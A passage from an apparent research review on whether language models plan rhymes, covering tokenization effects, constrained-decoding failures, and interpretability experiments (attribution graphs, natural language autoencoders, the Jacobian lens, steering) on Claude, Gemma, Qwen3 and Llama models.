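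Sound and spelling are easier to separate in Chinese, because each character stands for one syllable and its written form reveals much less about its pronunciation. *Phun-Bench* found that models generally beat people at giving the pronunciation of single characters, but did worse when they had to find a phrase that sounded the same as another. In one task, a model received a nonsense string and had to recover a common idiom with the same pronunciation. GPT-4o succeeded 62% of the time. Yet it could transcribe 99.6% of the strings and name the idiom from a transcription 94.6% of the time, so doing the two steps separately should succeed about 94% of the time. The model could produce the pronunciations but often failed to use them to connect words, which rhyming also requires.

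### Do tokens explain poor constrained writing?

If tokens were the main obstacle, models that read smaller units should have an advantage. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether two words rhyme. They left out rhyming pairs with the same last three letters so that spelling alone would not reveal the answer. ByT5-base, which reads individual bytes and has 580 million parameters, reached 81% at its best layer. Llama 3 8B, which reads ordinary tokens and is about 14 times larger, also reached 81%.

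Liao and Shi also made ordinary models process words one letter at a time by putting slashes between the letters, as in b/o/y. The best probe score rose from 66% to 79% for GPT-2 and from 80% to 85% for Llama 3.1 8B. But the slashes did not reliably help when they asked the models directly whether two words rhymed. Splitting words into letters made the information easier to extract with a probe without making the models much better at using it.

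Another of their experiments compares words whose tokens match their syllables with words whose tokens do not. To score the mismatch, they count the gaps between letters where only a token boundary or only a syllable boundary falls, then divide by the total number of gaps. If a tokenizer cuts "musical" into mus|ical instead of mu-si-cal, the two divisions disagree at three of six gaps, for a score of 0.5. In most models, probes predicted syllable counts much better for words that scored 0 than for words above 0.25. This comparison probably overstates the harm from tokens, because when every token is exactly one syllable, a probe can get the syllable count by counting tokens. The advantage for matching words was much smaller when probes predicted pronunciation, which they can't do by counting tokens.

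Training can also improve a model without changing its tokenizer. Liao and Shi fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 4,200 examples, some of which included pronunciations in a phonetic alphabet. The model improved at judging rhymes, counting syllables and transcribing words.

These experiments test models' knowledge of words, not finished poems. In 2024, Edman and colleagues expected character-level models to do well on CUTE, but they could not test this because they knew of none trained to follow instructions.

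Lipograms give more direct evidence about writing. *Most Language Models can be Poets too* (Roush, Basu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often GPT-2 broke a ban on the letter e when tested on books written without that letter. Its error rate fell from 28.2% before fine-tuning to 0.5% after five training passes through a set of such books. GPT-2 still processed text as tokens, so it must have learned which tokens to avoid.

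Roush and colleagues also built a constrained-decoding tool, which filters out tokens that break a rule. They noticed that models sometimes produce a word from smaller pieces even when the vocabulary contains the whole word as one token. A filter that blocks only the token "light" can therefore let the word through as "l" followed by "ight". A filter for a banned letter does not have this gap, because at least one piece of the word must contain the letter. When a banned word gets through in pieces, the failure is not evidence of poor planning, because it happens when the filter checks each token as if it were a whole word.

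Blocking a letter can also make a model misspell words. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral 7B to summarise the history of artificial intelligence without the letter a, and blocked every token that contained it. The output included "computionl" and "understnding", and sometimes used Cyrillic letters in place of Latin ones. The model kept starting ordinary words and leaving out the banned letter. Once it has written "underst", it cannot finish "understanding" without an a, and "understood" would seldom fit in the same place. To avoid the misspelling, the model would have to reject the word before starting it, so splitting words into tokens can add a small need for planning to a task that otherwise requires little.

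For rhyme, the best evidence against a simple token explanation comes from Maar and colleagues. They found that larger models generally rhymed more consistently than smaller ones, and that instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, rhymed better than their base versions. Models within a family share a tokenizer, so tokens cannot explain either difference.

Model families differ in their tokenizers. The Gemma 2 tokenizer keeps 72% of the rhyming words in the study whole, compared with 51% for Llama 3 and Qwen3. Among words that rhyme with "rare", Gemma 2 splits only a few, such as fla|ir, g|lare and des|pair. Maar and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using only first lines whose last word was a single token in every model. The results barely changed, although single-token words were slightly easier to rhyme, perhaps because they are more common.

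Reading tokens therefore does not by itself explain a model's failure to rhyme. A shared tokenizer could still hold back every model in a family to some degree, and the comparison would not reveal it.

### How to separate the causes

When a model fails at a constrained writing task, a researcher can test three abilities separately: recognising a violation, listing words that fit, and placing such a word where the rule requires it. Suppose that the first line of a couplet is "She swore she carried nothing undeclared", and the model follows it with "And hoped the guard would never search her bag". The tests might look like this:

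| Ability | Test | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise | Does "undeclared" rhyme with "paired", "infrared" or "bag"? | The model lacks knowledge of the sounds or cannot use it to answer |
| List | Name ten words that rhyme with "undeclared" | The model cannot find suitable words |
| Place | Write a second line that ends in "scared" | The model has trouble leading a line to a known ending |

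"Paired" and "infrared" test whether a model judges rhyme by spelling, since "paired" rhymes with "scared" and "infrared" does not. If the model accepts "infrared" and rejects "paired", its couplet may have failed because it misjudged the rhyme, and tokenization is a plausible cause. If it judges the pairs correctly but cannot name "scared", "shared" or "prepared", the problem is retrieval. Neither result is much evidence about planning.

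A model that passes all three tests and still writes lines ending in words like "bag" is more likely to be failing at planning. It can find a rhyme and can write a line that leads to a rhyme it is given, but it does not seem to choose one early enough on its own. Failing only the placing test would suggest trouble with backward planning, in which the chosen ending shapes the words before it.

Another check is whether a different last word would have fixed the failed line. Without its last word, the line reads "And hoped the guard would never search her", and no rhyme for "undeclared" completes it sensibly, so the earlier words had already ruled out a good ending. Suppose instead that the model had written "The guard looked up, but she had come equipped". Replacing "equipped" with "prepared" would give a good rhyme, so the mistake came at the last word and could have happened without a failure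 of planning. A researcher could collect many failed lines and count how many need only a new last word.

The tests need the same conditions as the original task. If the model can write out its reasoning when it lists rhymes but not when it writes the couplet, the comparison will exaggerate the difficulty of planning. A wrong answer to the recognition test may not mean that the model lacks information about letters, since Datta and colleagues found letter counts in activations even when models answered wrongly.

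The Phun-Bench results show why all three tests are necessary. GPT-4o wrote a sentence that rhymed with a given one 83% of the time when only the last syllable had to match, but only 7% of the time when the last two did. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 82% to 8%. DeepSeek-R1, which has the same base model but writes out its reasoning, fell only from 97% to 85%.

A two-syllable rhyme leaves fewer possible endings, so poor planning could explain the collapse, but so could difficulty finding any pair of characters that fits. Phun-Bench did not ask models to list such pairs. It examined the reasoning behind wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, and found two main kinds of error, both failures of recognition. The models picked out the wrong character as the last or next-to-last, or they put a character in the wrong rhyme group.

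Acrostics offer a better comparison. Both the ordinary and the terminal kind require the model to recognise and find words by their first letter, so a general inability to identify letters inside tokens cannot explain why models do so much worse on the terminal kind. Poor planning might explain it, as might a lack of practice with the terminal form.

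## Does Claude choose a rhyme before it writes the line?

Claude does choose a rhyme before it writes the line in some couplets. Anthropic researchers found candidate rhymes in the activations of three Claude models before the models had written the second line, and changing those candidates changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. The most detailed evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Lindsey and colleagues studied in March 2025. Experiments on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2026 used different tools and produced less complete results.

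### How an attribution graph works

Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder to imitate the parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku that process each token position separately, using 30 million features across all the model's layers. They call the result a replacement model. It uses the original model's attention patterns. Where the features fail to reproduce the original's activations, a correction term that nobody can interpret makes up the difference.

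To explain an output word, the researchers find the features that made it more likely, then the earlier features that activated those, and so on back to the prompt. The resulting diagram is called an *attribution graph*. Each node is a feature at one token position, and each link shows how strongly one feature affects another. Even a short prompt produces a huge graph, so the researchers remove the weaker parts and manually group features with related meanings.

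In one example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for state capitals to produce "Austin". It also shows a weaker, direct path from Dallas to Austin.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about Claude and test it by changing the same features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, Claude answered "Sacramento".

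### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

For the carrot couplet, the researchers traced the causes of "rabbit", the last word of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". An important part of the causal path ran through the newline token, which marks the break between the two lines. If Claude had improvised, the features for the rhyme and the topic should have come together only at the end of the second line.

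The path begins at "it" in "grab it", where features activate others that represent rhymes with "eet", "it" or "et". These rhyme features then activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token. At the end of the second line, the newline features activate another group that pushes the model to output "rabbit". Other features in the graph promote words with the "ab" sound of "grab", which may be why both candidates rhyme with both syllables of "grab it".

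The next word after the newline was "His", so the model did not have to produce "rabbit" or "habit" yet. But the features for "rabbit" also influenced words in the middle of the line. A second graph, for the word "like", showed the same newline features activating a group of features that usually precedes comparisons such as "like a". The planned word therefore seems to have helped set up the comparison that leads to it, which is backward planning.

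The graph also contains a feature that nobody has fully explained. It becomes active in the last layers, just before "rabbit", and makes "rabbit" *less* likely and the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely. Lindsey and colleagues found similar features in other tasks and suspect that they adjust the model's confidence.

### Changing the planned word

The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features on the newline token in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the model wrote a line ending in "habit". The earlier words in the line also changed to lead up to "habit".

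Another experiment tested whether it mattered where in the text the researchers intervened. They took a feature for "green" that had played the same planning role in a different poem. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated "green" at one token at a time, then measured the probability of each possible final word. The intervention changed these probabilities only when it was made at the newline token.

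This result partly answers Jacopin's objection that steering a model just before a rhyme may only influence its choice of the next token. Here, steering just before the rhyme had no effect, while steering a whole line earlier changed the ending. The "green" feature therefore seems to act as a plan that later words use, rather than directly making the model write "green" next. The planned-word features were active only on the newline token, so later positions must have retrieved the information through attention. But the replacement model copies its attention patterns from the original model, so the graph cannot explain how those positions come to attend to the newline.

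Lindsey and colleagues also injected "green" and "rabbit" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. These are some of the examples they list as successes:

| First line | Original second line | With "rabbit" injected | With "green" injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the moon, ending in "light" | "Illuminating the peaceful night" | "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." | "Upon the meadow's verdant green." |
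| About rain, ending in "fall" | "Nature's symphony, enchanting us all" | "Soft and slow like a timid hare." | "And all the world is wet and green." |
| About boxes of books, ending in "delight" | "Stacked to the ceiling, a bibliophile's might" | "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit." | "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green." |

The model also changed the words leading up to the new ending. It introduced a meadow before "green" and a path before "rabbit", and it described the pages of a book as hopping. However, the injected word overrode the rhyme, and none of the new lines rhymes with its first line. One of the listed successes ends in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature may sometimes convey the idea of the animal without determining the exact word.

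### How much the Haiku results show

Lindsey and colleagues found no planned word in about half of the poems. In those poems, the model may have improvised, or it may have planned with features that the transcoder failed to capture, so the share of poems with a planned word does not show how often Claude plans. The 70% from the injection experiment does not show this either, because it measures how often the model followed a plan that researchers had inserted.

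The method also gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried across all their tasks, and they published the successes. They describe these cases as proof that a mechanism exists, not as a representative sample.

Some of the agreement between a graph and the follow-up experiments is guaranteed by the method. When the researchers change a feature, they hold the activations up to a chosen layer at values that match the graph's predictions, so any effects they measure there must agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in what Claude writes. The poem results meet this standard well, because the new endings and the new words leading to them appear in the output.

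### Turning Claude Opus 4.6's activations into text

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the carrot test on Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Their tool describes an activation in ordinary sentences.

A *natural language autoencoder* uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an estimate of the activation. Both are trained to reduce the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² between the original activation *h* and the reconstruction *ĥ*. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when its description leads to a closer match, while the reconstructor learns directly from its errors. After training, the reconstructions captured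 roughly 60–80% of the variation in the activations, depending on the model.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of short passages. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries, instructed to describe what a language model would be thinking about as it predicted the next words. The verbalizer therefore started with a tendency to write about what might come next. It is also a capable language model, so it might guess that a verse about grabbing a carrot will end with "rabbit" even if the activation contains no such plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer more than the activation contains.

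On the newline token after "grab it", the verbalizer's description mentioned "rabbit" repeatedly and "habit" once or twice. To find out whether this reflected something that Opus 4.6 was using, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Subtracting the original reconstruction from the edited one gave a direction, Δ, which they added to the model's activation on the newline token:

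new activation = *h* + α‖*h*‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Dividing Δ by its length leaves only its direction, and α sets the size of the change relative to the original activation. When α was 0.5 or more, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet in "rabbit". The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", which appeared about equally often. One of the new lines was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at roughly 50%. Even when "rabbit" disappeared, fewer than 80% of the lines ended in "mouse" or "house", and some broke down into text such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Like the words injected in Haiku, neither new ending rhymes with "grab it".

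The edited description contained the word "mouse" many times, so the added direction may have made "mouse" more likely in general, as the researchers acknowledge. They steered only on the newline token, so the experiment does not show whether steering elsewhere in the line would have had the same effect. Lindsey and colleagues did check this for Haiku.

A stricter test replaced the whole activation on the newline token with the reconstruction from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently led Claude 3.5 Haiku to produce "mouse" when the autoencoder was applied at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the planning. The weaker results for Opus 4.6 may therefore come from reading the wrong layer. The plan might also be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction might be too inaccurate.

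The descriptions also contain invented details. For the carrot couplet, they mention an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that is not in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives another invented phrase, "Wearing my white jacket". One passage of the newline description puts "rabbit" immediately before the line break, where the prompt has "grab it".

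In tests on other texts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and that claims were more reliable when they appeared in the descriptions of several tokens. "Rabbit" appears in all five paragraphs of the newline description, so it is clearly a theme. But that is only one description of one activation, and the steering results are better evidence that the model was using the word.

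### A planned "fight" in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduces the *Jacobian lens*, a tool that lists the words an activation tends to make a model produce, immediately or later. A Jacobian is a table of how a small change in each input to a calculation affects each output. Here, the inputs are the numbers in an activation at one layer, and the outputs are the numbers in the final layer at the same position and all later positions.

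The researchers average these tables over 1,000 passages of text to get a single table, *J*, for each layer. The average reflects what an activation tends to make the model say across many texts, not just how the model uses it in one. To read an activation *h*, they calculate

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

Multiplying by *J* estimates the activation's effect on the final layer. The model normally uses the remaining steps to turn its final layer into a probability for each token. Norm rescales the numbers, and *W* here converts them into a score for each token. Unlike the probe that Ma and Rui trained on couplets, the lens needs no examples of rhymes.

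In one test, researchers gave the model the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the parts of the activations that represented "fight" and "light", leaving the rest unchanged, the line ended in "morning light" instead.

"Light" rhymes with "night", so the couplet still rhymed after this edit, unlike after the "green" and "mouse" edits. The edit also changed the word before the rhyme to suit the new ending. But the researchers made the exchange at every token position, so their result shows that the planned ending influenced an earlier word, but not that the model had already chosen that ending at the line break.

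The Jacobian lens also found planned rhymes in a larger set of poetry prompts. The researchers compared three tools for reading the activations at a point where the next token was a line break. The Jacobian lens found the planned word much more reliably than the logit lens, an older method that reads every layer as if it were the last. The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's next token, found almost none of the planned words. A tool trained to predict the next token can therefore miss a planned word that is present in the activations.

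The July paper contains two further results on verse, though neither is strong evidence of planning. In one experiment, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. Claude Sonnet 4.5's sonnets became much worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Translation and summarising also suffered, so the loss of planned rhymes may not be why the sonnets got worse.

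The other result comes from a test of tools for safety audits. An AI investigator assessed four claims about how Opus 4.6 planned the carrot couplet, and did about as well with the Jacobian lens as with a natural language autoencoder. The correct answers came from the autoencoder study, so the result is only partly independent support.

### Do two candidate words amount to search?

Lindsey and colleagues describe Claude 3.5 Haiku as considering several alternatives, because features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the same time. Both words rhyme with "grab it", and the model could write a sensible line ending in either. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead, as one would expect if it had kept "habit" as a second choice. But the sound of "grab it" was still available throughout the second line, so the model could also have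 found "habit" again after "rabbit" was suppressed.

Two active words, "rabbit" and "habit", give a search much less to compare than two drafted lines would. The published graphs do not show Claude working out how a line ending in "habit" would go, or rejecting that line because it was worse. "Rabbit" might be chosen only because the first line mentions a carrot, which strengthens "rabbit" but not "habit". The model would then be ranking words by how well they fit the topic and the rhyme, without exploring the line each would end.

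"Rabbit" and "habit" may together represent the rhyme family rather than two separate options. In another experiment with the Jacobian lens, a model read a list that began with "shark", and the lens immediately showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". The researchers concluded that the model was representing a shared category through its members rather than remembering many separate items. However, the "rabbit" and "habit" features have different effects, since suppressing one leads the model to the other word.

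It is also unclear when the model makes its final choice. In the Opus 4.6 experiment, the edited description included both "mouse" and "house", and the same kind of edit led to each about equally often. The activation on the newline token may therefore have narrowed the ending to a few words, and the final choice may have depended on what the model happened to write next. For the original carrot couplet, Lindsey and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token, which removes this source of variation.

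A chess-playing network provides better evidence of looking ahead through a sequence of steps. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the network represented good future moves and used them to choose its current one. The Claude experiments identify the word at the end of a line and show that it affects some of the words before it, but they do not reveal a representation of the whole sequence of steps leading to that word.

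Changing the topic of the first line would be a simple test of whether the model's choice of rhyme depends on meaning as well as sound. If the man grabbed a cigarette instead of a carrot, "habit" should become the stronger candidate on the newline token. Ranking alone could explain that result, though. Evidence of search would need a candidate that starts out ahead and then falls behind because the model cannot find a good line that leads to it.

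## Do open-weight models choose the rhyme early, and does it shape the line?

In open-weight models, the rhyme sound is usually available before the second line begins, and changing it at that point changes how the line ends. Researchers disagree about whether it also shapes the words in between. Maar and colleagues conclude that it does in every model they tested, down to 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen find little sign of this in couplets by Qwen3 models, and Nainani and colleagues conclude that Gemma 2 2B improvises when it completes the carrot couplet. Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests, but Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen also disagree about two models that both teams tested.

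### Changing the rhyme from the end of the first line

Maar and colleagues studied 23 Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote most of their material, 1,050 first lines in 10 rhyme families. To move a model from one rhyme family to another, they used the steering vector described earlier, which is the difference between the two families' average activations, multiplied by 1.5.

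The researchers added the vector at either the last word of the first line or the newline token after it. They tried every layer at both positions and kept the combination that worked best for each model and pair of families, so their results show steering at its best. Each model then wrote 1,000 couplets for each of 20 pairs of families, starting from first lines not used to build the vector. The project's page on Manifund, a funding site, lists a computing cost of 600 to 800 dollars.

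When steered, most models ended the second line in the target rhyme family about as often as they normally rhymed with the first line. The steered rate was much lower than the normal rate only in the two models weakest at rhyming, the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B.

Hanna and Ameisen obtained a weaker version of the same result with transcoder features. Qwen3 32B wrote 985 first lines on 43 topics, and smaller Qwen3 models completed them. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, rhymed about 60% of the time, or about 80% if words that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page", are counted as rhymes.

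Qwen3 represents the parts of a rhyme with separate features. For words like "stayed", one feature represents the vowel and another the final *d*. To replace a rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the original sound's features at the end of the first line by −3 and added the features of a different couplet's rhyme at seven times their usual strength. Qwen3 14B then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if words that shared only its vowel also counted. Their automatic rule for finding rhyme features misses some of them, so parts of the old rhyme may have remained and lowered these rates.

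Both experiments show that activations at the end of the first line control the rhyme, but not that the model has already chosen an ending for the second. Those activations have to encode the sound of the line's last word, because any later rhyme depends on it. If a researcher changes the activations at "brick" to encode the sound of "rain", even a model that doesn't choose its rhyme until the end of the next line will look for a word that rhymes with "rain", because the intervention changed the sound it has to match.

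This objection applies less to steering on the newline token, since a line break has no sound. But in tests by Maar and colleagues, steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui, using activation patching, likewise found that Gemma 3 27B relies on the newline and that large Qwen3 and Llama models do not. For most open models, the case for planning therefore depends on evidence from the middle of the second line.

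### How the rhyme reaches the second line

Maar and colleagues traced most of the effect of steering in Gemma 2 9B to two attention heads. Attention heads are small units that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. These two, in layers 30 and 31, attend to the last word of the first line and the newline after it. The researchers ran the model without steering but replaced the two heads' output with that from a steered run.

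One test began with the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". The model's usual second line was "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and steering towards "rain" changed the ending to "sun and rain". The two versions first differ after "enduring", where the model must choose between "every" and "sun". The table gives the model's score for the first word of the steered ending minus its score for the first word of the usual one, so a positive number means the model favours the steered ending.

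| Usual ending | Steered ending | No steering | Two heads replaced | Full steering | Share of the effect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "every trick" | "sun and rain" | −2.60 | 4.61 | 5.48 | 89% |
| "in vain" | "quite sick" | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 | 59% |
| "where true joy will sing" | "bathed in golden light" | −14.50 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 93% |
| "day and the night" | "ages they sing" | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 | 66% |

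The two heads were enough to reverse the model's preference for its usual ending in three of the four couplets. These are only four examples, and the researchers chose positions where steering had a large effect, so the percentages do not describe the average word in a line.

The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they have a large effect only at certain words, usually near the end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen found a similar process in the larger Qwen3 models, which start the second line with little planning. About halfway through, features that signal the approaching end of a line become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. This carries the rhyme features into the second line, where they stay active until the model produces a rhyming word.

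They tested this by changing the end-of-line signals. When they suppressed the signals in the second line, fewer than 20% of the couplets, all of which had rhymed before, still rhymed in models above 0.6 billion parameters. When they strengthened the signals near the start of the line, the models produced a rhyming word more than two tokens early and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

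Gemma and Qwen3 therefore seem to handle couplets similarly. Both encode the rhyme at the end of the first line and use it mostly late in the second. The rhyme could influence the few words before the line's ending, such as "sun and" before "rain", but the models don't seem to compose the whole line around a chosen ending.

### Does the new line lead to the new rhyme?

Steering changes the middle of the line. When Maar and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B from words like "see" to words like "light", its most likely second word changed from "it" to "all". Hanna and Ameisen measured how many tokens a steered line shared with the original before the two diverged. Steering made the lines diverge earlier than ordinary random sampling did in Qwen3 8B and 14B, but not in the 0.6B and 1.7B models.

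But a line can change without leading any better to the new rhyme. Maar and colleagues examine this with a *regeneration test*. They remove the last word from a second line that the model has written, then have the model supply the last word again without seeing the first line. The model now has nothing to rhyme with, so its only clues are the remaining words of the second line.

The test can detect differences like the one in the brick couplet, where the steered line leads to its rhyme much more clearly than the usual one does. Given only "And stood for years, enduring sun and", a model will probably supply "rain". If the line instead begins "And stood for years, enduring every", the model could easily supply "storm" or "winter", and there is little reason to expect "trick".

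Maar and colleagues count how often the new last word belongs to the intended rhyme family. Their estimate of chance is the average rate at which it belongs to each of the other families. All the models beat chance on lines written without steering. For lines written with steering, the new word belongs to the target family about as often as it belongs to the intended family for unsteered lines. The researchers conclude that models prepare for a rhyme as they write, and that models with 1 billion parameters can do this too, though less well.

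A shared subject could produce some of this result without any planning. Many first lines that end in "night" or "light" are about darkness or the sky, and a second line on the same subject will often lead to "light" even if the rhyme did not influence it. The steered lines partly rule this out, because they follow first lines from a different rhyme family. But the steering vector comes from lines that end in words like "night", so it may carry their subject as well as their sound. Maar and colleagues replaced some sets of lines that relied too heavily on one word with sets built around 17 different words. That reduces the problem but does not remove it, since many -ight words have related meanings.

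The regeneration test also does not show how far ahead the model prepared for the rhyme. In "Soaring above bathed in a golden", the word "golden" alone makes "light" a likely ending. A model could pass even if the rhyme began to affect its word choices only two or three words before the end.

Hanna and Ameisen used a different test and got a different answer. They also removed the last word, but they kept the first line in the prompt and left the steering on. They compared the model's original second line with the one it wrote under steering. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line. If steering had made the line prepare for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after the steered line.

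Hanna and Ameisen also gave the model the steered line with the steering turned off. It returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the steered line often left that rhyme possible. After the original line, the figure was close to 100%. The difference might mean that the original line led more clearly to the original rhyme, but the second figure is inflated because they included only couplets that rhymed in the first place. They conclude that Qwen3 shows forward planning in couplets but no strong backward planning.

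Their test could miss a modest effect. With the first line in view and the steering on, the model can retrieve the new rhyme again just before the last word, so the rest of the line may not help it much. Even in the best model, steering produced the new rhyme only about 40% of the time. When steering failed to convey the new rhyme at all, the model would have had no new rhyme to prepare for, and including those couplets would dilute any benefit in the others.

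Hanna and Ameisen did find signs of planning over shorter distances. In a minority of Qwen3 14B's couplets, a feature for a specific rhyming word was active before the model wrote that word. For example, a feature that promotes "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". They then activated such features while models continued simple children's stories. With the "night" feature, a sentence about a girl who saw a cat and followed it became "She saw a cat in the night", and a feature for "dream" led to phrases such as "had a recurring dream". Even in Qwen3 14B, though, only about 10% of the outputs contained the target word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to suit it.

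### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen found stronger backward planning when the planned word was only one word away. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should lead to "an accountant". Their test contains 458 descriptions of professions and objects. The correct article is "a" for 353 of them and "an" for 105, so a model that always chose "a" would be right 77% of the time.

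The two smallest Qwen3 models did that. All the models were right on more than 80% of the descriptions that call for "a", but of the models whose activations the researchers examined, only Qwen3 14B passed 80% on the descriptions that call for "an". The 4B and 8B models scored between the 14B and the two smallest.

The transcoders showed features for the coming noun at the word "is". In Qwen3 14B, a feature for "accountant" activated other features that promote "an". To check that the model used the noun features, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero, which made models less likely to choose "an" in sentences they had got right. Multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely in sentences they had got wrong. Multiplying them also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so the smaller models seem to have a less reliable form of the same mechanism. The smaller models had far fewer noun features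 active when they failed to choose "an" than when they succeeded, while Qwen3 14B had many active in both cases.

The noun features work largely through later features, including those that promote a particular article. When the researchers strengthened the noun features while holding all other features fixed, most of the benefit disappeared. This counts against the simpler explanation that the "accountant" feature just happens to raise the score of "an" directly.

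The model might also have memorised "an accountant" as a single phrase and produced "an" as its first word. Hanna and Ameisen think this is unlikely because Qwen3 makes similar choices in sentences such as "there is 1 dog", where the words are less likely to be stored as a phrase.

Changing the noun features had an effect almost entirely in sentences that call for "an", perhaps because the model uses "a" by default. This suggests that models plan when a simpler habit would give the wrong answer. In a couplet, a model can often avoid planning by finding a rhyme that fits late in the line.

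### A planned word in Gemma 2 2B

Nainani and colleagues look for a specific planned word, not a rhyme family. They use sparse autoencoders, which, like transcoders, rewrite a model's activations as a small number of features. A feature counts as evidence of planning only if it meets two criteria:

- **Future-token encoding.** The feature promotes a word that the model will write later. The researchers convert the feature's direction into a score for every token in the vocabulary and check whether the later word is among the highest.
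- **Precursor influence.** The feature passes the suppression test described earlier: without it, the model takes a different route and never writes the word.

Checking every feature at every layer and position of a 100-token prompt would take about 42 million experiments. The researchers reduce this number by first isolating the features that account for most of the model's next prediction, then testing related features in groups.

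Given the carrot couplet, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No group of features met both criteria at any point in the line. Among the features that led the model to choose "habit", some responded to sounds such as "et" and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". Features that promote "habit" itself mattered only at the last step. Nainani and colleagues infer that the model improvised, combining sound and subject late in the line.

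The line supports this reading, because "crunchy" suits a carrot but is an odd way to describe a habit. A writer who had already chosen "habit" would probably have used a different adjective. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, suppressing "rabbit" produced "a powerful habit", where the adjective suits the noun.

This is a single couplet, though, and the method could miss a plan. The autoencoders cover only the part of each layer that processes token positions separately, not the output of attention, which carries the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B. Nainani and colleagues also took the autoencoders from another project, which had trained them on the base model, and applied them to the instruction-tuned one.

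Other work on Gemma 2 2B supports the same conclusion. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) steered the base version with differences between average activations, much as Maar and colleagues did. The method could change "Paris" to "Berlin" in a factual question with a probability of 39%, but the probability was below 0.5% for each of 20 rhyme groups. Jacopin later found that interventions at the newline also left the rhyme unchanged. In the same paper, however, a closer copy of Maar and colleagues' method did affect how often Gemma 2 2B rhymed, so the earlier failure may have depended on procedural details.

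### Model size and instruction tuning

Larger models generally do better on all these measures. In the tests by Maar and colleagues, larger models' second lines led back to the rhyme more often. Hanna and Ameisen found that as Qwen3 models got larger, control over the rhyme improved before the ability to prepare for it. In their samples, the 0.6B model followed "Two hearts entwined where vows take root" with "And where the stars are born, they sing", which doesn't rhyme, while the 14B model wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit".

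But much of this trend may reflect better rhyming rather than more planning. All the measures used by Maar and colleagues rise and fall with a model's ability to rhyme, as they would if weak models failed to use the sound of the first line. Among couplets that rhymed reliably, the measures of how early steering took effect were largely independent of the others. These timing measures also differed little between small and large models. Using the rhyme earlier did not always help, because some models reached a suitable rhyming word before the line would naturally have ended.

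The tools may also work better on some models than on others. Jacopin applied the steering method of Maar and colleagues to different models with the same multiplier. The average difference in activations between rhyme families had a length of 11.5 in Llama 3.2 3B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so the same multiplier changed the two models by very different amounts. That multiplier lowered the rhyme rate from 60% to 30% in the Llama model, while a slightly smaller one raised it by 20 percentage points in the Gemma model. The gap in length may partly reflect the overall size of activations, which varies between models. Even so, the success of steering cannot be used to rank models by how well they plan.

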